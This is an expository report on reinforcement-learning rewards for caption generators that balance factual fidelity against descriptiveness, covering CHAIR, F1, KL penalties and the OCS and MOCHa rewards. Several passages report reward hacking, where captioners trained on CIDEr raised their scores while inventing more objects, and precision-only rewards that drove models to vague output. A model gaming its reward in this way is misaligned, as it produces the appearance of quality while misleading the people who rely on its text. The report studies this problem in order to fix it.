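# Reinforcement learning with rewards for both factual fidelity and descriptiveness in generated text

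## Fidelity, descriptiveness and training on whole-text scores

Text generators turn an input into prose, such as a photograph into a caption, a long document into a summary, an X-ray into a medical report, or a question into an answer several paragraphs long. People want the result to be correct and to contain enough relevant detail to be useful. These aims conflict because every added detail could be wrong, and a generator can avoid most mistakes by writing very little. In the extreme case, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

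Reinforcement learning is one way to train for both fidelity and descriptiveness. The generator produces complete texts, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Most of the difficulty is in finding a score that reflects both correctness and detail.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, measured the tension between fidelity and descriptiveness by prompting two captioning models from 2023 for short and for detailed captions. When InstructBLIP was prompted for a short caption, 2.4 per cent of the objects it named were absent from the picture, compared with 27 per cent when it was prompted for a detailed description. The figure for mPLUG-Owl rose only from 22.8 to 26 per cent, so caption length alone does not explain the errors. Newer systems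 are much better at combining fidelity with descriptiveness. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, scored captions with DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness against reference captions. GPT-4o scored 45.8, GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.8.

### One photograph, three captions

Suppose a photograph contains ten facts worth reporting. There is a cat; it is grey; it is asleep; it lies on a table; the table is wooden; a laptop is next to the cat; the laptop is open; a cup is next to the cat; the cup is blue; there is a window in the background. Three generators produce these captions:

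- Vague: "A cat on a table."
- Detailed: "A grey cat asleep on a wooden table next to an open laptop and a cup."
- Embellished: "A grey cat asleep on a wooden table next to an open laptop, a cup and a phone."

There is no phone in the picture.

A *claim* is a single statement from a longer text that a person or a program can check separately. The vague caption contains two claims (there is a cat, it is on a table), the detailed caption eight and the embellished caption nine. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls this unit an "atomic fact" and defines it as a short statement with a single piece of information. A *hallucination* is a statement in generated text that the input or the facts do not support. In these captions, the hallucination is the phone.

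*Fidelity* is the degree to which the input or the facts support what a text says. *Descriptiveness* is the degree to which a text conveys the relevant content available. Counting claims turns each of them into a fraction:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct claims in the text}}{\text{all claims in the text}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant facts the text states}}{\text{all relevant facts}}$$

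Precision measures fidelity and recall measures descriptiveness. Their harmonic mean, F1, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Caption | Claims | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Detailed | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Embellished | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

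Precision alone gives the vague and the detailed caption the same perfect score. *FActScore* (2023), which measures precision in long answers from language models, warns that a model may score higher if it often declines to answer or generates fewer facts. F1 avoids this problem because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is low. An ordinary average would have given the vague caption a fairly high score of 0.60.

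But F1 has an oddity too, because the phone, the only falsehood in any of the captions, lowers the score by less than 0.05. Whether that penalty is fair depends on the reader. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, cite a study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, in which some cared more about coverage and others more about correctness. Some scorers weight one more heavily than the other. For example, one of the judge prompts in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes an instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission.

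The fractions also rest on assumptions. *OpenFActScore* lists those behind its own count, among them that every fact has the same weight and that whether the source supports it is never in dispute. In the cat example, the colour of the cup counts as much as the presence of the cat. The ten facts were also a choice, and nobody has a full list for a real photograph. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two ratios over sets of basic facts and states that these sets are unobservable, so a scorer has to approximate them. One common stand-in is a *reference*, a text, usually written by a person or a stronger model, that the scorer compares with the generated one. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) instead measures recall with questions that the judge model has to answer from the caption, without seeing the image.

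Research groups use different terms for the two goals. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, use "fidelity" and "adequacy", Tang and colleagues use "correctness" and "completeness", and Nguyen and colleagues use "correctness" and "coverage". *FActScore* uses "factual precision", and *ClaimDiff-RL* names the failures instead, as "hallucinated visual claims" and "missing facts". The definitions differ in detail, mostly in what counts as a relevant fact, but the two underlying goals are the same. This report calls them *fidelity* and *descriptiveness*.

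### Checking claims by machine

Training needs scores for many thousands of texts, so a program has to do the checking. Two older tools recur throughout this field.

An *entailment model*, or NLI model (for natural language inference), is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, supplied 570,000 human-written sentence pairs for training such classifiers. According to *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018), the writers saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and had to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

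If the first text is "A grey cat is asleep on a wooden table", then "An animal is resting" follows from it, "The cat is chasing a bird" contradicts it, and "There is a phone on the table" is neutral, because the first text doesn't establish whether there is a phone. Neutral statements make it harder to catch hallucinations by comparing a caption with a reference. A reference that doesn't mention a phone doesn't rule one out, so the comparison is better at finding contradictions than added details.

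CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, counts objects. A program reduces each word in the caption to its singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for 80 common object types, so that "player" becomes "person". It then checks the resulting types against the objects that people had marked in the image or mentioned in their own captions of it:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{named objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

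The embellished caption names a cat, a table, a laptop, a cup and a phone. One of these five objects is invented, so the caption scores 1/5, or 0.2. The vague and detailed captions both score zero. A companion measure, CHAIR$_s$, is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Since 1 − CHAIR$_i$ is precision over objects, CHAIR, like any precision measure, doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out. Nguyen and colleagues pair it with object recall for that reason.

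CHAIR's other weakness is its list of 80 types. Ben-Kish and colleagues give the example of a child playing the drums, captioned "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no hallucination in this caption because "guitar" is not on the list and "man" and "child" are grouped as synonyms.

### Why imitating references falls short

The ordinary way to train a generator is to have it predict references one word at a time. For an input $x$ with reference $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, training minimises the loss

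$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This pushes up the probability of each reference word, given the reference words before it.

Suppose the reference ends "next to an open laptop", and the model gives "laptop" a probability of 0.7. The loss for that word is −log 0.7, about 0.36. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.3 goes to "computer", which would be true, or to "toaster", which would not, because it has no term for whether the alternatives are supported.

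Ben-Kish and colleagues describe the problem as one of scale, because training works on single words while factual support is a property of the whole sequence. The word "phone" cannot be judged right or wrong until the statement is complete. If an image shows no phone, "a cat next to a phone" is wrong, but "there is no phone on the table" is right.

Word-by-word prediction already scores a whole text in one sense, because the losses for the single words add up to the negative log-probability of the entire reference. Predicting one word at a time is therefore not clearly the cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting a model to the distribution of language itself causes errors, even when the training data contain none. By their analysis, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.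 A more precise objection to imitation is that its loss measures closeness to the references rather than support for the claims.

Models trained to stay close to references also learn their faults. Tang and colleagues note that captions written by people are often incomplete and sometimes incorrect. They can also be too short. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) attributed terse captions to training on short ones, which leads models to put too much probability on the marker that ends a text. Their untuned models wrote 10 to 12 words per caption on a set of photographs whose reference captions average 136.

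Training also differs from use. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model never generates anything during imitation. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including the bad ones, and errors can accumulate.

F1 and CHAIR cannot directly replace the loss in gradient-based training, which depends on how a tiny change in the parameters changes the loss. Both scores are computed by counting things in a finished text. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the words the same, so the score stays the same too. When a word does change, the score jumps. The score is therefore not differentiable, and training has no gradient to follow.

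### Rewarding whole texts

Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with probabilities of texts. The generator becomes a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over possible texts $y$ for an input $x$. A *sequence-level reward* $r(x, y)$ is one number for a whole generated text. Training looks for parameters that make the expected reward as high as possible, and one round of it goes like this:

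1. Sample several texts from the current policy.
2. Score each finished text.
3. Adjust the parameters so that texts with above-average scores become more probable and the others less.

The third step follows from an identity that underlies the algorithm REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. Any procedure that returns a number can supply it, including a formula, a classifier or another language model acting as judge. The baseline $b$ is a comparison score, such as the average, that makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms, refine this step.

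The effect of a sequence-level reward on a particular error depends on what else the policy is producing at the time, as the three captions show. Suppose the starting policy produces the vague caption 60 per cent of the time and the other two 20 per cent each, and the reward is F1. The average reward is 0.55. The vague caption, at 0.33, becomes less probable, while the detailed caption (0.89) and the embellished one (0.84) both become more probable. Training therefore *encourages* the invented phone at first, because the phone shares a score with eight correct claims. Once the vague caption has become rare and the other two are about equally common, the average rises to 0.87. The embellished caption is now below average and starts to become less probable.

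*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applied REINFORCE to text generators, with BLEU and ROUGE as rewards. Both measure how many short word sequences a text shares with its reference. In captioning, the approach is also called self-critical sequence training, after the version Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Their reward was CIDEr, a similar measure that compares a caption with several human ones. Their baseline was the score of the caption the model produces when it picks the most probable word at every step. Training then made sampled captions that beat this score more probable. On the standard benchmark of the time, the best CIDEr result rose from 104.9 to 114.7.

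A caption could score well on CIDEr even if it contained invented objects. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, one model's caption for a picture of a woman on the phone said she was sitting on a bench that was not there. One of the three objects mentioned was therefore invented, giving a CHAIR$_i$ of 0.33. The caption still got a CIDEr score of 0.87, against 0.54 for another model's caption without the bench. Rohrbach and colleagues also compared five captioning models before and after self-critical training. The share of captions with an invented object rose for three models, stayed level for one and fell for one. In the worst case, it rose from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent while the model's CIDEr score improved by almost ten points. This is an early instance of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the goal it stands for.

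### The KL penalty

Most training of this kind therefore comes with a restraint. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over texts from the current policy. The *KL penalty* grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. In practice, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives at the end of the text while the penalty is spread over the individual words.

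Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use the penalty to preserve some variety in the output, to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is still reliable, and to help keep the text coherent and on topic. Nguyen and colleagues use it because a captioner rewarded only for objects may otherwise produce a bare list of them.

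The effect of $\beta$ is easy to calculate for the cat example. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the objective, which multiplies each text's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy still produces the vague caption 34 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the vague caption almost disappears, but the phone remains in 38 per cent of captions because F1 scores the detailed and embellished captions almost equally. With $\beta = 0.01$, the phone appears in only about 1 per cent, but such a weak penalty leaves the policy much freer to exploit any other flaws in the reward. The alternative is to keep $\beta$ unchanged and choose a reward that deducts more for a false claim.

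The penalty is common but not universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeeded without it. Those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used rewards computable by fixed rules. Scores for captions and summaries mostly come from fallible models, so the case for keeping the penalty is stronger for those tasks. The same paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

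## What happens when only one goal is rewarded

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy from its reference model, but the reward still determines the direction. A short calculation shows that rewarding only precision pushes a generator towards producing almost no text, while rewarding only recall pushes it towards including every claim it can generate.

### The value of one more claim

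Suppose a text makes $k$ claims, and each has some chance of being correct. The expected precision of the text is the average of these chances, $m$. Adding a claim with chance $p$ changes it to

$$\frac{km + p}{k+1} = m + \frac{p - m}{k+1}.$$

The new claim raises expected precision only if $p$ is greater than $m$. For example, a claim with a 90 per cent chance of being correct lowers the expected precision of a text whose claims average a 95 per cent chance.

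If only recall is rewarded, even a claim that is almost certainly false is worth making. When there are $N$ relevant facts and each correct claim states a different one, a new claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p/N$ to expected recall, which is positive whenever $p$ is above zero.

Take an image with 8 relevant facts and a captioner that could make six claims about it, with chances of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20. If it adds them one at a time, surest first, the two scores move like this:

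| Claims made | Chance of the newest claim | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.943 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.883 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.504 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.705 | 0.529 |

Precision falls and recall rises with each added claim. A policy trained only on precision does best by stopping after one claim, which reports about an eighth of the facts. A policy trained only on recall does best by making all six claims, although the last is false four times out of five and adds just 0.025 to recall. A reward that combines the two can put the stopping point in between, depending on how it weights them.

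This happens even if the captioner doesn't estimate any of these chances, because captions that include the doubtful claims score lower on average under a precision reward.

Real captions also allow some tricks that the table leaves out. A policy can raise a precision reward with claims that are certain but useless, such as "there are objects in this picture", or by calling a laptop "a device", so it can become vague without becoming brief. A caption with no claims has a precision of 0/0, and if the scoring program counts that as perfect, no other caption can score higher. Under a recall reward, a policy unsure of a cup's colour can name every colour, since one of them must be right.

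### Training on precision alone

Nguyen and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the first failure by training InstructBLIP separately with two rewards and comparing the results. One reward was $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, which is precision over the objects named. The other was the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which is F1 over objects, with recall defined as the share of the image's objects that the caption names.

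Suppose the objects listed for the cat photograph are the cat, the table, the laptop and the cup. "A cat" then gets a perfect 1 from the precision reward but only 0.4 from OCS. The embellished caption, which names all four objects and the invented phone, gets 0.8 from the precision reward and 0.89 from OCS, so the two rewards rank the captions in opposite orders.

The training left InstructBLIP's own weights untouched. It adjusted only a "soft prompt", a string of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the instruction, plus a small component that PPO uses to predict rewards. The instruction asked for a detailed description in one of eight wordings. The policy wrote up to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per caption, and both rewards came with a KL penalty. The images came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and COCO's annotations supplied the list of objects in each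 one. On the test images, the results in per cent were:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| OCS | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

These percentages can be converted to rough counts by treating them as if they were pooled over all the images. For every 100 objects actually present, the untuned model's output included about 98 objects, of which 71 were real and 27 invented. The output of the model trained on precision included only 22, of which one was invented. The output of the model trained on OCS included 75, of which five were invented. The precision reward removed about 25 invented objects and 50 real ones, while OCS removed 21 invented objects and about one real one. Compared with OCS, the precision reward raised precision by half a point but lowered recall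 by almost 50 points.

The calculation predicts the collapse under the precision reward. The OCS model's small loss of recall is more surprising. It means that most of the invented objects could be told apart from the real ones, and that the model already had much of the information needed to do so.

Simply asking for caution worked far less well. Nguyen and colleagues also tried putting one of eleven handwritten warnings before the instruction, such as an order to describe only what is clearly visible. The share of invented objects fell from 25.8 to 20.9 per cent, and recall fell from 71.3 to 63.1. (The untuned model's error rate is 25.8 per cent in some of their comparisons and 27.1 in others.)

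The OCS model's captions were also shorter, averaging 81 tokens against 110. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to dropping redundant and invented details, and argue that nothing essential was lost. Object recall supports them, but only for the 80 object types that CHAIR counts. In one of their examples, the untuned model describes a skier passing orange flags and invents a snowboarder, some spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift. The trained model drops the invented details, but also the flags, which Nguyen and colleagues do not mark as invented. It adds that the snow creates "a serene and focused atmosphere". OCS doesn't register the missing flags or the added atmosphere because neither is among the 80 object types.

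This reward also needs a list of the objects in every training image. To test it without human annotations, Nguyen and colleagues took the lists from two versions of YOLO, an object-detection program, keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.7. The share of invented objects fell from 25.8 to 7.8 per cent with either version, compared with 6.8 per cent with human annotations. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 59.1 to 25.5 per cent with the older version and 22.3 per cent with the newer one, compared with 17.8 per cent with human annotations.

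Those are good results, but the comparison leaves out recall, which I expect a detector to lower. If the detector misses a real cup, a caption that mentions the cup is counted as wrong, and the policy learns to leave cups out. A high confidence threshold makes such misses more common.

Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences, such as the half point of precision between the two rewards, could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 50-point difference in recall. On COCO, the reward and the test also count the same 80 object types, which makes the trained model look better than it is. The improvement was smaller on Visual Genome, which has more objects per image and where the scoring is not limited to those types. Invented objects there fell from 22.3 to 15.6 per cent. OCS also scores only objects, so it doesn't penalise a caption that calls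 a blue cup red or wrongly puts the cat under the table.

InstructBLIP is a 2023 model, so its error rates are weak evidence of how the best captioners of 2026 perform. The loss of detail is less specific to one model or measure. Ben-Kish and colleagues also found it when they rewarded captions only for not contradicting the references.

### Training on similarity to references

The opposite of that experiment would be to reward only recall. The closest example in the older captioning work is training on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. CIDEr isn't pure recall, because words that match no reference lower the score. But it has no special penalty for falsehood. Mentioning an invented object lowers the score in the same way as mentioning a real object that the references omit.

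Such a score rewards guessing when the guess is often right. Many beach photographs contain surfboards, so "surfboard" is a reasonable guess for any beach photograph. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) shows a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock. One captioning model mentioned a surfboard and another a frisbee, but neither object was there.

Ben-Kish and colleagues list results for three older captioners, all designed to reduce hallucination, before and after reinforcement learning on a similarity score:

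| Captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object (%) | Named objects that are invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIIC | 119.0 → 133.1 | 5.3 → 7.7 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| COSNet | 127.4 → 141.1 | 4.7 → 6.8 | 3.2 → 4.2 |
| UD-L+Occ | 110.7 → 125.2 | 5.9 → 5.8 | 3.8 → 3.7 |

CIDEr rose by about 14 points for all three. Hallucination rose for two and barely changed for the third, falling by 0.1 points.

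The exception, UD-L+Occ, is Biten and colleagues' own system. It receives a list of detected object labels along with the image, so it relies less on guessing. They also trained it partly on altered captions, such as one describing a fork playing with a dog, to weaken its learned associations between objects.

Biten and colleagues' other results only partly support the labels as an explanation. Adding labels lowered the amount of hallucination in two captioner designs before CIDEr training, but it prevented the increase during CIDEr training in only one of them. In that design, CIDEr training raised the share of captions with an invented object from 10.1 to 11.9 per cent without labels, but lowered it from 6.4 to 5.9 per cent with them. In the other design, AoA, the share rose from 7.1 to 7.8 per cent even with labels.

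Rohrbach and colleagues' comparison of five captioners looks slightly worse for CIDEr when hallucinations are counted per object instead of per caption, because the share of invented objects rose for four of the five. They suggest that CIDEr penalises invention too weakly. They also tested a captioner trained to fool a classifier that tries to tell its captions from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of its captions containing hallucinations also fell, from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent. This suggests that the problem is the CIDEr reward, since moving beyond word-by-word imitation did not increase hallucination in this case.

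All of these increases are small compared with the collapse in recall that Nguyen and colleagues saw. This is to be expected, because the references are short and a caption that listed everything imaginable would match them badly. Training on CIDEr therefore never pushes a policy as far as the bottom row of the six-claim table.

### Does more detail have to mean more error?

The six-claim example assumes that the captioner runs out of claims it is sure about. If all six claims had a 0.98 chance of being correct, the captioner could make them all without lowering its expected precision. There is some dispute about whether real captioners run out of claims they are sure about.

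The simplest evidence for a conflict is the prompting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which InstructBLIP invented far more objects when asked for detail. A second pair of prompts produced a similar gap: InstructBLIP invented 5.0 per cent of the objects it named in short captions and 25.8 per cent of those in detailed ones. mPLUG-Owl showed hardly any gap.

Longer captions are more likely to contain an error partly because they name more objects. If every object has a 5 per cent chance of being invented, a caption that names two objects has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and one that names ten has a 40 per cent chance. The share of captions with an error therefore makes detailed captions look less reliable even when the error rate per object is constant. InstructBLIP's rate per object did rise, so the number of objects can't fully explain its increase in errors.

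Measurement error is a more serious objection. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO images and then checked by hand the hallucinations that CHAIR reported. Over 55 per cent were not hallucinations. Some of these false reports came from CHAIR's word matching, which found an orange in "orange juice" and a bowl in "toilet bowl", and counted a car when the caption stated that there were no cars. Others involved real objects that the annotators hadn't mentioned, like a laptop's keyboard or a distant traffic light.

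Both kinds of mistake should be more common for detailed captions, which contain more incidental words and more small objects. A hand check by Ben-Kish and colleagues fits this. They examined CHAIR's decisions for four models that write short captions and counted 8 false alarms among the 39 reported hallucinations. That rate of 21 per cent is well below 55 per cent, though the numbers are small and the models different.

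False alarms probably don't explain the InstructBLIP result. If 55 per cent of its reported errors on long captions were false alarms, the real rate would still be about 12 per cent, more than double the highest figure for short captions. The true rate could be higher, because CHAIR doesn't count invented objects that aren't on its list.

Feng and colleagues agree with the other side that a captioner's earlier words can mislead it. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote that there were five people in a scene, but its most likely answer became four when they hid its first sentence. To avoid this, they generate short facts about the image in parallel, so that none can influence another, then choose a varied set and have the model combine them. They scored the results with measures of precision and recall based on CLIP, a model that rates how well images and texts match. For LLaVA-1.5, recall rose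 from 26.07 to 26.48 and precision from 28.78 to 28.87. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 26.20 to 27.08, but precision fell from 26.26 to 26.10. These differences are tiny and the measure is new, so they are weak evidence that captions can gain detail without losing accuracy, though they do show no large loss.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) confirmed that invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. To find out why, they cropped the image to about a third of its area in one experiment, and in another they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the hallucinations appear earlier.

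This makes sense if the model is running out of things it can recognise, because the two sentences in the prompt use up the surest claims and the model starts on the doubtful ones sooner. It should not happen if length itself is to blame.

Zheng and colleagues used this idea to predict which objects a model was likely to invent. For example, they added the words "There is also" to a finished caption and looked at what the model wrote next. They then made the suspect words less probable during writing. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's errors without making its captions much shorter or less complete. With the most probable word chosen at each step, precision over objects rose from 73.7 to 78.7 per cent, while recall went from 80.3 to 80.1 per cent and length from 100.8 to 100.0.

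Many other methods have not improved both fidelity and descriptiveness. *ReflectCAP* (2026) notes that existing remedies for hallucination mostly raise precision without a comparable gain in recall. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such remedies improved one at the expense of the other on CHAIR, and points out that a model can inflate either score by writing more or less.

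Newer captioners do not always make more errors towards the end of a caption. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, divided the captions of six models into quarters. A verifier compared each sentence with detailed human references and marked it as supported, contradicted or generic (neither matching nor conflicting with the reference). Contradictions peaked in the middle, about 10 percentage points above the first quarter on average. In three of the six models, the final quarter had fewer contradictions than the first.

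Generic material increased toward the end, from 10 per cent of the first quarter to 28 per cent of the last. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the calm and pleasant overall atmosphere. So a single caption can fail in both ways, first by guessing at details and then by making statements too vague to be wrong. Some of the sentences counted as generic may be good, though, because the category also includes correct details that the reference omits.

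Comparisons between models also provide evidence, but they are easy to misread. Across six video captioners, *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) found a correlation between omissions and factual errors of −0.02 with one error detector and +0.71 with another. A trade-off would produce a clearly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.52 when the analysis covered only captions that reviewers had rejected, but this was an artefact. A rejected caption must have something wrong with it, so one that omits nothing probably contains an error, which makes the two faults seem to exclude each other.

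Six models is a very small sample, and even if a larger one showed no trade-off between models, there could still be one within a model. All of a better captioner's claims are more likely to be correct, so it can omit less and invent less than a worse one. But a reward for recall alone will still push it to make even the claim least likely to be correct.

Training can, however, raise the chance that a sentence is correct. Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small recent model, with a reward that gave credit for facts in the reference and deducted for contradictions. It also gave extra credit for correct fine detail in the middle of the caption and penalised generic sentences at the end and excessive length. On one of their two test sets, the average caption grew from 257 to 412 tokens. On a mixture of both sets, the share of supported sentences in the final quarter rose from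 29.0 to 43.6 per cent, and the share of contradicted ones fell from 29.8 to 23.5 per cent. Contradictions in the middle half also fell, from about 42 to 35 per cent.

The captions gained less content than their length suggests. The number of facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43, which works out to about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. On the other test set, the same calculation gives an increase from 12 to 14.

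Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which replaced the separate terms for the middle and the end of the caption with a single weight that grew towards the end. In the final quarter, 30.7 per cent of sentences were generic, slightly fewer than the 32.9 per cent under the full reward. But contradictions there rose to 29.1 per cent, almost the level of the untrained model.

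## A weighted sum of contradiction and similarity scores for captions

The simplest way to reward both goals is to score them separately and add the scores. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *MOCHa*, did this for one-sentence captions of photographs, and retitled the paper *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* when they published it in 2024. "Open-vocabulary" means that the reward, unlike CHAIR, has no fixed list of objects. For a generated caption $\hat c$, the reward is

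$$r = \alpha\, r_f + (1-\alpha)\, r_a + \beta K.$$

Here $r_f$ measures fidelity, $r_a$ measures descriptiveness and $\beta K$ is the KL penalty. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two goals.

### The contradiction score

The fidelity term comes from an entailment model, a version of the language model BART trained on a broad collection of labelled sentence pairs. It compares the generated caption with each of the photograph's $m$ reference captions and gives a probability $p$ that the two contradict each other. The term is

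$$r_f = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - 2\,p(\hat c, c_j)\big),$$

which is −1 if the caption certainly contradicts every reference and 1 if it contradicts none.

The entailment model compares each caption with the reference captions rather than the photograph, on the assumption that a caption that contradicts a correct description must be wrong. The score uses only the probability of contradiction, so a neutral caption can score as well as one that follows from the reference. Requiring entailment would penalize any true detail that the references omit.

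Averaging softens the penalty when only one reference mentions the disputed detail. Suppose one of five references says the cat is grey, and the caption calls it black. If $p$ is 0.9 for that reference and 0.05 for the other four, the average is 0.22 and $r_f$ is 0.56. Without the colour mistake, $r_f$ would be 0.9. Using only the reference with the highest $p$ would give −0.8, but then one bad reference or one mistake by the entailment model could ruin a good caption's score.

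### Matching words by meaning

MOCHa measures descriptiveness with BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed to recognise paraphrases that older measures based on shared words often miss. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two of the older measures, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

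BERTScore first runs both texts through a language model that turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar uses tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar their directions are, and is 1 when the directions are identical.

Each token in the caption is then paired with the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Pairing in the other direction gives the recall. For a reference with tokens $x_i$ and a caption with tokens $\hat x_j$, all scaled to length 1,

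$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\, x_i \cdot \hat x_j \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, x_i \cdot \hat x_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

These are precision and recall over words, and a single word is neither true nor false. High precision here means that the caption's words have close matches in the reference.

Raw scores fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score $b$ for random pairs of sentences and rescaled each score to $(F_1 - b)/(1 - b)$. Ben-Kish and colleagues also rescale $F_1$, to between roughly −1 and 1, to make it comparable with the contradiction term. When there are several references, Zhang and colleagues compute a score for each and keep the highest.

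BERTScore is a poor check on facts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A true paraphrase scored higher than a false one about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. BERTScore did better than the other measures they tried, but a reward based on it would still let many false captions through.

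### One caption scored

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the references are "A grey cat asleep on a table next to a laptop" and "A cat sleeping beside an open laptop", and the policy writes "A black cat asleep next to an open laptop".

1. The probability of contradiction is 0.90 for the first reference and 0.10 for the other, which doesn't mention a colour. The average is 0.50, so $r_f = 1 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0$.
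2. The rescaled BERTScore is 0.70. Most of the words match, and "black" and "grey" have similar embeddings because both are colours.
3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms add up to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.35$.
4. The KL term is $K = -\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of this caption under the current policy and the starting model. If the policy has made the caption 7.4 times as probable, $K$ is −2. With $\beta = 0.06$, this takes off 0.12 and leaves a reward of 0.23.

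Changing "black" to "grey" might lower both contradiction probabilities to 0.05 and raise the BERTScore to 0.74. The sum of the two terms would then rise from 0.35 to 0.82. Nearly all of the increase comes from the contradiction score, and only 0.02 comes from BERTScore.

### Training

Ben-Kish and colleagues started from captioners already trained to imitate COCO captions word by word. In each round, they sampled 10 captions of up to 40 tokens for each of 10 photographs. They made less probable words more likely than usual so that the captions for each photograph would differ.

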